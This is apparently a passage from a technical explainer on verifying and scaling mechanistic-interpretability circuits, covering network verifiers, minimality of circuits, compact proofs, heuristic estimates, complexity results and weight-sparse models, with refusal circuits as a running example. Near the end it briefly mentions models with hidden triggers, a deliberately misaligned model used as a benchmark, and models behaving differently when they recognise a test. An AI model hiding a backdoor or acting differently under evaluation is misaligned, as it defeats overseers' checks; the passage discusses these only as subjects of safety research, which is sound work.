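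Before adding a candidate to the record, the engineer should check that it helps on other failing prompts and isn't needed for everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows why both checks matter. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts for the same task, but disabling them damaged other tasks just as much. Circuits made of neurons mostly affected their own task, but few of the neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. If no candidate passes both checks, the engineer should list the failing inputs as unexplained and remove any claim that the record covers them.

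The engineer used the failing prompt to choose the amendment, so that prompt can't also be evidence that the amendment works. The new test needs fresh prompts of the same kind, plus ordinary ones to check that nothing else got worse. If the engineer tests 300 independent prompts of the failing kind and finds no mismatches, they can be 95% confident that the amended record is wrong on no more than about 1% of such prompts. If the test reveals mismatches and the engineer amends the record again, the next test needs another fresh set. The engineer should also repeat the original search, since an attacker may look for failures that random prompts would miss.

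## Proving bounds on circuits

Engineers can search at length for an input on which a circuit fails and still miss one. A proof can rule out such failures for a stated set of inputs. Researchers have tried to produce these proofs in two ways. Some run a general-purpose verifier, which needs no explanation of how the network works. Others use an understanding of the network's mechanism to keep the proof short.

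### How a network verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output. It either finds an input in the region that produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists. The algorithm that checked the ACAS Xu networks was an early example.

Consider a network with one input x and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and any output y above 1.5 is forbidden. The simplest verifiers pass lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out outputs above 1.5. The network is safe, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The verifier's bound is looser because it allows both neurons to be at their maximum together, which no single x can cause.

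When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region into cases:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Neither half can reach 1.5, so the property holds everywhere. But the number of cases can be a problem, because if 30 neurons could each be active or inactive, the verifier might need to check 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

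Better bounds reduce the need to split. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. These two limits add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN calculate such linear bounds and split only where the bounds are still too loose. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, these tools can handle networks with millions of parameters and routinely certify moderately large image classifiers, but transformers remain a major challenge. One reason is that attention multiplies activities together, so linear bounds fit it poorly.

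### Proving that a circuit matches its model

Verifiers normally check one network, whereas a claim about faithfulness compares a circuit with its model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who wrote *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, get round this by joining the two. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and feed both the same input. In the copy, they fix every component outside the circuit at a constant, such as zero. The verifier treats the pair as one large network and looks for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If it proves that there is none, then for every input z in the region

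‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

Proving a bound can catch errors that sampling misses. In the two-neuron network, suppose a researcher proposes that h₁ alone is the circuit for inputs from −0.1 to 0.5, with δ = 0.05. The circuit and the model agree perfectly on samples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But their outputs differ by h₂, which reaches 0.1 when x is −0.1. This exceeds δ, so the verifier would reject the circuit.

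This guarantee, which the researchers call input robustness, still depends on the constant chosen for the removed components. Miller and colleagues showed how much that choice can change a faithfulness score. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. For each sample input, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the model's for any activity in the removed components that some input in the region could produce. To check this, the researchers run the circuit's half of the pair on the sample and the full model's half on any input in the region. The full model supplies the activity for the removed components. In the example, h₂ can be anything from 0 to 0.1. On the sample 0.4, the circuit's output can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5, and the circuit fails this test too.

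The researchers tried both guarantees on image networks from the annual verifier competition and similar work. The circuit components were neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolution filters for small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). They ran the same greedy search twice. One version removed a component if the circuit still matched the model on sampled inputs, and the other removed it only if the verifier proved a match throughout the region. The table gives averages over 100 batches of images, with one circuit per batch.

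| Dataset | Sampled: size | Sampled: held throughout region | Sampled: seconds | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

The guarantee held throughout the region for every certified circuit, but only because the search kept any component whose removal would have broken it. The sampled circuits' results are more informative, because all of them had passed the sampling test, yet most failed on some input very close to the images used in it. Avoiding these failures took only one to three extra components on average, but far more computation, about 50 minutes for a CIFAR-10 circuit instead of a quarter of a second.

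The results for patching were similar. Circuits found by setting removed components to zero held for 38% to 58% of batches, and those found by replacing removed components with average values held for 33% to 63%. The certified circuits again always held and were about the same size, but each one for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes.

These proofs cover only small neighbourhoods around particular images. They also differ from the guarantee in *Certified Circuits*, which concerns changes to the dataset used to search for the circuit. For refusal, nobody can define a comparable region around the harmful requests, but engineers could define one around a circuit's internal activity. They might prove that whenever the output of the harm-detecting heads lies within certain limits, the refusal heads push towards refusal by at least a set amount. They would still have to estimate from samples how often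 harmful prompts produce activity within those limits, so the full argument would be only partly proven.

### Four grades of minimality

The verifier can decide whether a smaller circuit still matches the model, but the search has to decide which smaller circuits to try. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a toy model. The model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

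| v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | Always 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit matches the model if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | What breaks the match | Example | Remaining weakness |
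|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component | v₁ to v₅ | Only v₁ is known to matter |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches at all | v₁ | None as regards size |

The last two circuits in the table both compute x₂ exactly but share no components. Proving that nothing can be removed from a circuit therefore doesn't show that it is the only circuit that fits. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem by listing every circuit in a small network.

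Stricter grades of minimality need more checks. In a model with 100 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 checks. One pass through every component, much like ACDC, takes 100. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but takes 5,050 checks in the worst case. If each check took the verifier a minute, the first search would take about 7 minutes, the second 100 minutes, and the third up to about three and a half days.

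Even the longest of these searches can stop too early. The researchers give the example of a network with components ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x, whose output is the first minus the second plus the third. For positive inputs, removing any one component changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though removing the first two together would leave the output unchanged.

The cause is a lack of monotonicity. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. In the XOR model, v₁ alone passes, but v₁ and v₂ together compute x₁ XOR x₂ and fail. A search that starts from the full model and removes one component at a time may therefore need to go through a failing circuit to reach a smaller one that passes. In that case it misses the smaller circuit, because it rejects any removal that produces a failing one.

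If the test is monotonic, one pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search ended with circuit C, but a proper subset C′ also passes the test. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the search considered removing c, the remaining components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they would have passed the test. The search would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

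Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic when it requires both guarantees and two conditions hold. First, the region for patched values must include the region for inputs. Second, if two parts of the network can each have some activity on some input in the input region, a single input there must be able to produce both activities. The second condition is hard to meet. The two-neuron network fails it on inputs from −1 to 1 because either neuron can reach 1, but not both on the same input. Backups that switch on only when another component is off would fail it for the same reason.

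To find the smallest possible circuit, the researchers use blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every matching circuit must include at least one. Suppose component C is essential for refusal and either A or B must accompany it. The blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, and the smallest circuit takes one member from each, such as A and C. In the experiments, the researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three components. The size of the smallest group that includes a member of every set found is a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some circuits from the greedy search met that limit, which proves that no smaller ones exist.

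For a safety record, the blocking sets may be more useful than the smallest circuit. The circuit {A, C} omits the backup, B, but engineers can see from the blocking set {A, B} that an edit would have to disable both A and B to stop the refusal if it left C intact.

### Using an understood mechanism to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on a model's average accuracy over all its possible inputs, not just those near a few examples. Their proofs concern how well the model meets its task specification, whereas Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit matches its model.

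The task, Max-of-4, is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 small transformers on it from different random starting points. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run every model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

The models use a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 20 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 17. The order of the numbers has little effect.

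With this knowledge, the researchers wrote proofs that need far fewer calculations than trying every input:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 141 trillion | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million | Attention and copying can be checked separately |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | Larger numbers also get more attention, whatever the last number is |

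The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, so if the model is right on these simpler sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, the proof checks sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64³, or about 262,000. The proof takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

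Sub-cubic proofs can't check each possible third number separately, so they group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the head copies whichever would do the most harm. The whole group counts as correct if the model would still answer correctly, and as wrong otherwise, even though the model may get most or all of it right. The guarantee of 70.2% therefore means that this short argument can't rule out failures on 30% of inputs, not that the models actually fail that often.

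A proof of this kind replaces the unexplained parts with the worst values they could take, rather than with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The resulting bound can measure how good an explanation is. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be higher for models in which the preference for larger numbers accounted for more of the attention. The researchers failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the weights do the copying.

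Each argument applied to every model with this architecture, so the researchers only had to rerun the calculation for each model. They tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 models and confirmed the approach on 604 more, trained on lists of other lengths. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2025 follow-up in which Wu, Jaburi, Gross and others study networks that learn group operations, such as addition on a clock face. These networks are still small, and their tasks have exact right answers.

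### Why small errors make a bound useless

Some sub-cubic proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. The guarantee was this low because the proofs assumed unexplained errors would combine in the worst possible way, not because the models were worse.

A simpler version of the problem arises when a quantity is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always zero, but a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 and −10, so it can only guarantee that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues avoid some of these losses by moving the shared variation into one part before taking the minimum. Without this step, their main sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

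That remedy works only if the researchers know what the parts share. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating their product by its one dominant pattern leaves a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors reinforced one another, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

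Worst-case error bounds get looser with depth. In a made-up example, each layer adds an unexplained error of up to 0.01 and can triple any error it receives. The worst-case total is 0.01 after one layer, 1.2 after five, 11 after seven and 295 after ten. If the model prefers refusing to complying by a logit difference of 5, a proof might succeed for the first six layers, but after seven the bound would allow either answer.

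In practice the errors probably point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. If 10,000 components each contribute an error of 0.01 with a random sign, the typical total is about 1, while the worst case is 100. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it also shows that the errors don't all add up in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they don't, and suggest aiming for typical-case estimates instead of worst-case guarantees.

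### Heuristic estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center has pursued that idea. Wu and colleagues, whose method for rare outputs appeared in the previous section, replace proof with a calculation that tracks as many relationships between activities as is computationally feasible and treats the rest as negligible.

For each layer, the method calculates the average activity of each neuron, then how pairs of neurons vary together, and then relationships among three or more neurons. These quantities are called cumulants. Keeping more orders of cumulants takes more computation but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

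The two-neuron network shows why the relationships matter. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, each neuron has a variance of about 0.34. If the neurons were independent, the variance of y would be the sum of their variances, about 0.68. But one is always zero when the other is active, so their covariance is about -0.16. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the correct variance of y is about 0.36.

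In wide networks with random weights, most such relationships are weak, so a few orders are enough. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently wide network and a sufficiently small target error. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. On networks with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Errors still build up with depth, but much more slowly than in a worst-case proof.

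The estimates can also guide training. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a catastrophic event that never appears in the sample, but an estimate calculated from the weights could give that event some probability, which training could then lower. As a first demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to imitate another without running samples through either. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

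Trained weights, unlike random ones, contain structure that training selected. Wu and colleagues suggest separating that structure from a random remainder, probably with the help of the training history. They also conjecture that, given that history, reasoning from a network's weights can estimate its behaviour as well as any other method. They call this conjecture bold, since it would mean predicting how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

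A heuristic estimate is weaker evidence than a proof because it can be wrong without warning. In a model with a hidden trigger, training has made several components work together on inputs that almost never occur. An estimate that treats those components as unrelated could greatly underestimate the risk. The researchers list adversarially chosen networks as an open problem.

### How hard it is to find the right circuit

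Better software may make verifiers faster, but some questions about circuits are hard for any algorithm. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many such questions by difficulty for MLPs, treating each neuron as a component. Since transformers contain MLPs, the results also matter for neuron-level searches in language models.

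Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions can be *checked* in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give such an algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, and therefore that P differs from NP.

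| Question about an MLP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most a given size match the model on one input? | NP-complete |
| Does a circuit of at most a given size match it on every input? | Σ₂-complete, probably harder still |
| How many such circuits are there for one input? | #P-complete, a class for counting problems |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output when ablated? | NP-complete for one input |
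| Which small set appears in every circuit that matches on all inputs? | NP-hard |
| What is a quasi-minimal circuit for one input? | Polynomial time |

The first two rows differ because a proposed circuit is harder to check for every input than for one. A computer can check a single input by running the circuit and comparing the outputs. Checking every input requires solving a second hard problem for each proposed circuit, which is determining whether it fails on any input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

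Even approximating the smallest matching circuit is hard. The researchers rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, and those that can get within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out several kinds of randomised algorithm. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the problem easier in general.

ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and the researchers suggest this explains both its successes and the unnecessary components it leaves in.

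One of the more useful results for safety concerns checking for backups. An engineer picks a set H of components and asks whether a behaviour on one input survives the removal of any group of up to k of them. Answering this is hard in general, but the difficulty depends on the size of H, not the size of the network. Ten suspected components form at most 1,024 groups, so engineers can check a short list exhaustively on each test prompt.

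These are all worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the questions easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### What the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many hardness results, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.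 Both come with computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean.

Adolfi and colleagues don't rely on this hypothesis for the results above, but their results rest on several other assumptions:

| Assumption | What it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P differs from NP | No polynomial-time algorithm for the NP-hard questions | Open, and widely believed |
| Σ₂ differs from NP | Matching on every input is harder than matching on one | Open |
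| FPT differs from W[1] | Keeping depth and similar quantities small doesn't make the search easy | Open, with one fewer argument in its favour |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Precise minimum running times for many other problems | False |

FPT is the class of problems that become manageable when some chosen quantity, such as depth, stays small. Researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems lie outside it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this, but the hypothesis is false, so it no longer supports the belief. The belief may still be true because, as Computational Complexity points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

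Belief in P ≠ NP also has firmer support than the hypotheses that fell. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) compares it with the old belief about how fast an algorithm can solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The presumed difficulty of about 15 to 20 known problems depended on that belief, which a result that autumn overturned. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, by contrast, would give one for every problem in NP.

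The new algorithm might seem to help circuit discovery, since Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete questions into SAT and using existing SAT solvers. But the translation can add many variables, which may cancel the gain. The gain is also tiny at practical sizes. The running time is roughly

2^(n log log n / √log n)

up to a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor. Taking that constant as 1 and logarithms to base 2, a problem with 65,536 variables has log n = 16 and log log n = 4. The exponent is then n × 4/4, or n, which is no better than trying every combination.

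### What AI-written software proofs change

Writing proofs used to be a bottleneck too. Experts have historically needed years to formally verify ordinary software, which made verification impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude can now write such proofs for existing code. Anthropic did the work with its partner Theorem, and the researchers include Gross and Agrawal.

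Claude proved that each of 239 test programs, built from 123 open-source libraries, exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input below 64 megabytes. The guarantee holds for a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs are far longer than people would write by hand. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines in total, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

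For neural networks, this removes much of the labour. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proof strategies by hand, but an AI could now try thousands of variations of such strategies on a new model. Nobody would have to trust the AI's reasoning, because a separate program checks each proof. Engineers could also have an AI verify the ordinary software that a circuit guarantee depends on, including the network verifier and the code that runs the model. A bug in either could invalidate the guarantee.

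Writing the specification is harder. Users agree that a library shouldn't crash, and the libraries already had tests that software could convert into formal statements. Developers have no formal statement of "refuse to help with serious harm". An AI could propose one, but people would still have to decide whether it forbids the right things.

Proofs about programs are also possible because programmers divide code into functions and usually have a reason for each step, which a proof can follow. Nobody wrote a network's weights with reasons in mind, so a proof about them needs either an explanation of the mechanism or a check of a huge number of cases. Checking every case isn't feasible even with AI labour, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. An AI that works out a network's mechanism could therefore contribute more than one that only writes proofs,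 but it would still have to show why the unexplained errors don't accumulate.

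## Extending the work to large deployed models

Most circuits described so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters or were found by studying how a larger model handled one short prompt. Deployed assistants are often bigger, read much longer inputs and take many steps to finish a task. Each difference makes a circuit harder to find or check.

### What feature dictionaries leave out

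A trained dictionary only approximates a model's activity. To measure what it misses, researchers replace the activity at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and check how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They often report "loss recovered", which compares this drop in performance with the drop from setting the activity to zero.

That measure can flatter a poor dictionary. In a made-up example, a model has a loss of 2.0. No amount of training could bring the loss below 1.7, and each hundredfold increase in training compute halves the excess over 1.7. Inserting the dictionary raises the loss to 2.3, while zeroing the layer raises it to 12. The loss recovered is then

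(12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 97%

But the excess has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, so the model now predicts text no better than one trained with a hundredth of the compute.

The real losses may be about this large. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He extrapolated this from general scaling curves, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right curve for a given model is hard to find. Bushnaq also pointed out that studying a circuit means inserting dictionaries at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

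Newer designs haven't solved the problem. In the best cross-layer transcoder described earlier, only about 62% of the influence from prompt to output avoided the error nodes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the approximation error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away".

For a refusal circuit, the dictionary's average error matters less than whether the activity it misses carries information about refusal. Engineers can test this by patching only the missed activity from a harmful request into a harmless one. If the model then refuses, the dictionary has left out something that belongs in the circuit record.

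### Many components and shifting attention

Describing a circuit in neurons avoids the dictionary's error but gives engineers more to describe. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to keep the increase in loss small. One behaviour may need far fewer, but nobody knows how many a broad disposition such as honesty would need. The DeepMind team also includes superposition across layers and self-repair among its reasons for thinking near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach. Self-repair would be a problem even for a single refusal circuit.

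Attention is a separate difficulty because attribution graphs hold it fixed. Researchers studying harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, but the number of pairs grows quickly. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score for those positions has 10,000 possible contributions.

The number of positions grows too. A head can compare each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions. That is 210 for a 20-token prompt and about 5 billion for a 100,000-token transcript. Engineers can't examine them all, so they have to choose the heads and positions that matter before they know how the circuit works.

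### Decisions that span thousands of steps

Most circuit methods explain a single token, usually the first word of a reply. An AI agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, run programs and read their output before it does anything harmful. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same request can lead to different transcripts that depend on different components of the model.

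Small errors in the record matter more over a long task. Suppose a record predicts each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would predict every token correctly in about 37% of 1,000-token transcripts and about 0.005% of 10,000-token transcripts. Engineers don't need a perfect record, because most tokens have little to do with safety. But they do need to know which tokens matter, and the harmful decision may not happen at any single token. If a user divides a cyberattack into steps that each look harmless, a circuit for recognising harm may never become active.

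Engineers can narrow the search by rerunning a transcript many times from different points. If the agent does something harmful in 5% of the runs that start before a certain sentence and 80% of those that start after it, engineers can concentrate on that sentence.

Analyst time is another limit. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method revealed, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. If about a quarter of the prompts yielded a satisfying explanation, as with Anthropic's attribution graphs, that work would produce about 250 explanations, none of which would cover a long task.

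### How much of the analysis AI can do

Researchers have automated much of this work, but some steps are easier to check than others. They can now find candidate components largely by calculation. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, built a pipeline that uses gradients to trace circuits of MLP neurons from start to finish. It doesn't need a trained dictionary, so researchers can apply it directly to any version of a model.

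Arora and colleagues tested the pipeline on a question that Anthropic's researchers had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. The result is similar to Anthropic's, which suggests that the two-step explanation doesn't depend on the choice of components. However, the question is short and has a known structure, whereas refusal has no agreed list of steps.

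The next step is to describe each component. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. They then gave the descriptions to another model and tested whether it could use them:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict its activity token by token and substitute the predictions for the real values | Restored 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
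| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activity than anywhere in a 10-billion-token collection |

The second test is the most relevant to a circuit record because it checks whether a description is good enough to replace the component. It covers only strong activations, but according to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their effect when their activity is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

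The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and its description gives the right answer 95% of the time for both active and inactive passages. Of a million passages, the description would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be right. Descriptions can also miss a second, rarer function. One neuron in the study responds mostly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to tornadoes. A refusal neuron with an overlooked second function could be harmless in almost every test and still cause a failure.

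Another approach is to translate a model's activations directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the text. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, so the first learns to write informative descriptions.

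Anthropic tested these descriptions on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents that used other methods, and they could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This is a harder test than Anthropic's earlier study of a hidden goal, in which the researchers already knew the answer. But training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can contain mistakes that don't affect the reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The descriptions also don't describe a circuit, because they cover what a vector contains but don't identify the components that produced it or use it later.

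AI is weakest at judging which components cause a behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did only a little better than chance when it ranked similar-looking features from their standard descriptions. Agents can make up for poor guesses by running more experiments, since a patching test gives the same result whoever proposed it. But an agent that tries thousands of hypotheses will find some that pass by luck, so it should have to test its final record on unseen prompts chosen by a person or a separate program.

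### Training models that are easier to check

Researchers can train models with simpler circuits instead of developing better tools for ordinary models. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they argue that circuits built from dictionary features may partly reflect the chosen dictionary rather than the model. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron has so few connections that researchers can follow them directly.

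The method trains models as usual, except that after each update it sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code, then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the correct quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues defined a circuit's components finely, as individual rows and columns of the weight matrices. For each task, they trained switches to remove as many components as possible while keeping performance at a set level. They replaced each removed component's activity with its average over all the training data, which is stricter than using its average over the task's own prompts.

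The core of the quotation-mark circuit contains two neurons and two attention channels. One neuron is active on any quotation mark, and the other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model closes it with the same kind of mark. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

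Sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. When he announced the work, Gao wrote that developers would probably never be able to train frontier models directly this way.

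Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary (dense) model, with "bridges" that convert the activity of one into the activity of the other at each layer. A researcher can find an understandable component in the sparse model, change it, and convert the change into an edit of the dense model. In early tests, some of these edits changed the dense model's behaviour as expected. However, the bridges introduce their own errors, so engineers would have to test a converted circuit in the dense model as they would any other circuit.

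A small circuit can also be unfaithful to the full model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a project from Anthropic's Fellows programme, replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the full models do the tasks. The search rewards any set of components that does the task well, even if the full model does it differently. Yu and colleagues' refusal circuits had a similar problem, since they refused far more often than the intact models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the weight-sparse project, concedes that replacing components with averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and that randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

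The essay reports that a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day, and suggests that better measures of interpretability could lead to a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses the weights outside the chosen circuits. Because a component that does one job on a narrow task may do others elsewhere, the paper uses language models to study individual weights across the whole training distribution.

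The main doubt is still whether the method can scale. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the method, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would extend to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which must involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. A more realistic first use might be a small guard model that only screens requests. Even that would be a big step, since the guard models that Feng and colleagues tested have 1 to 8 billion parameters.

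### Why two laboratories changed course

In a December 2025 post, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It said it made the change mainly because more capable models now show behaviours worth studying, such as acting differently when they recognise a test, and because it was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, both its own and others'.

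Its experience with sparse autoencoders shaped this view. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mostly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activity. It later concluded that it had learned little from these scores about whether the autoencoders were useful. Its prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, although they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

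The team's favourite counterexample comes from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently in tests. Steering with a direction computed from a single pair of prompts worked best among the methods they tried, which included dictionary features. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, but well enough to change its behaviour.

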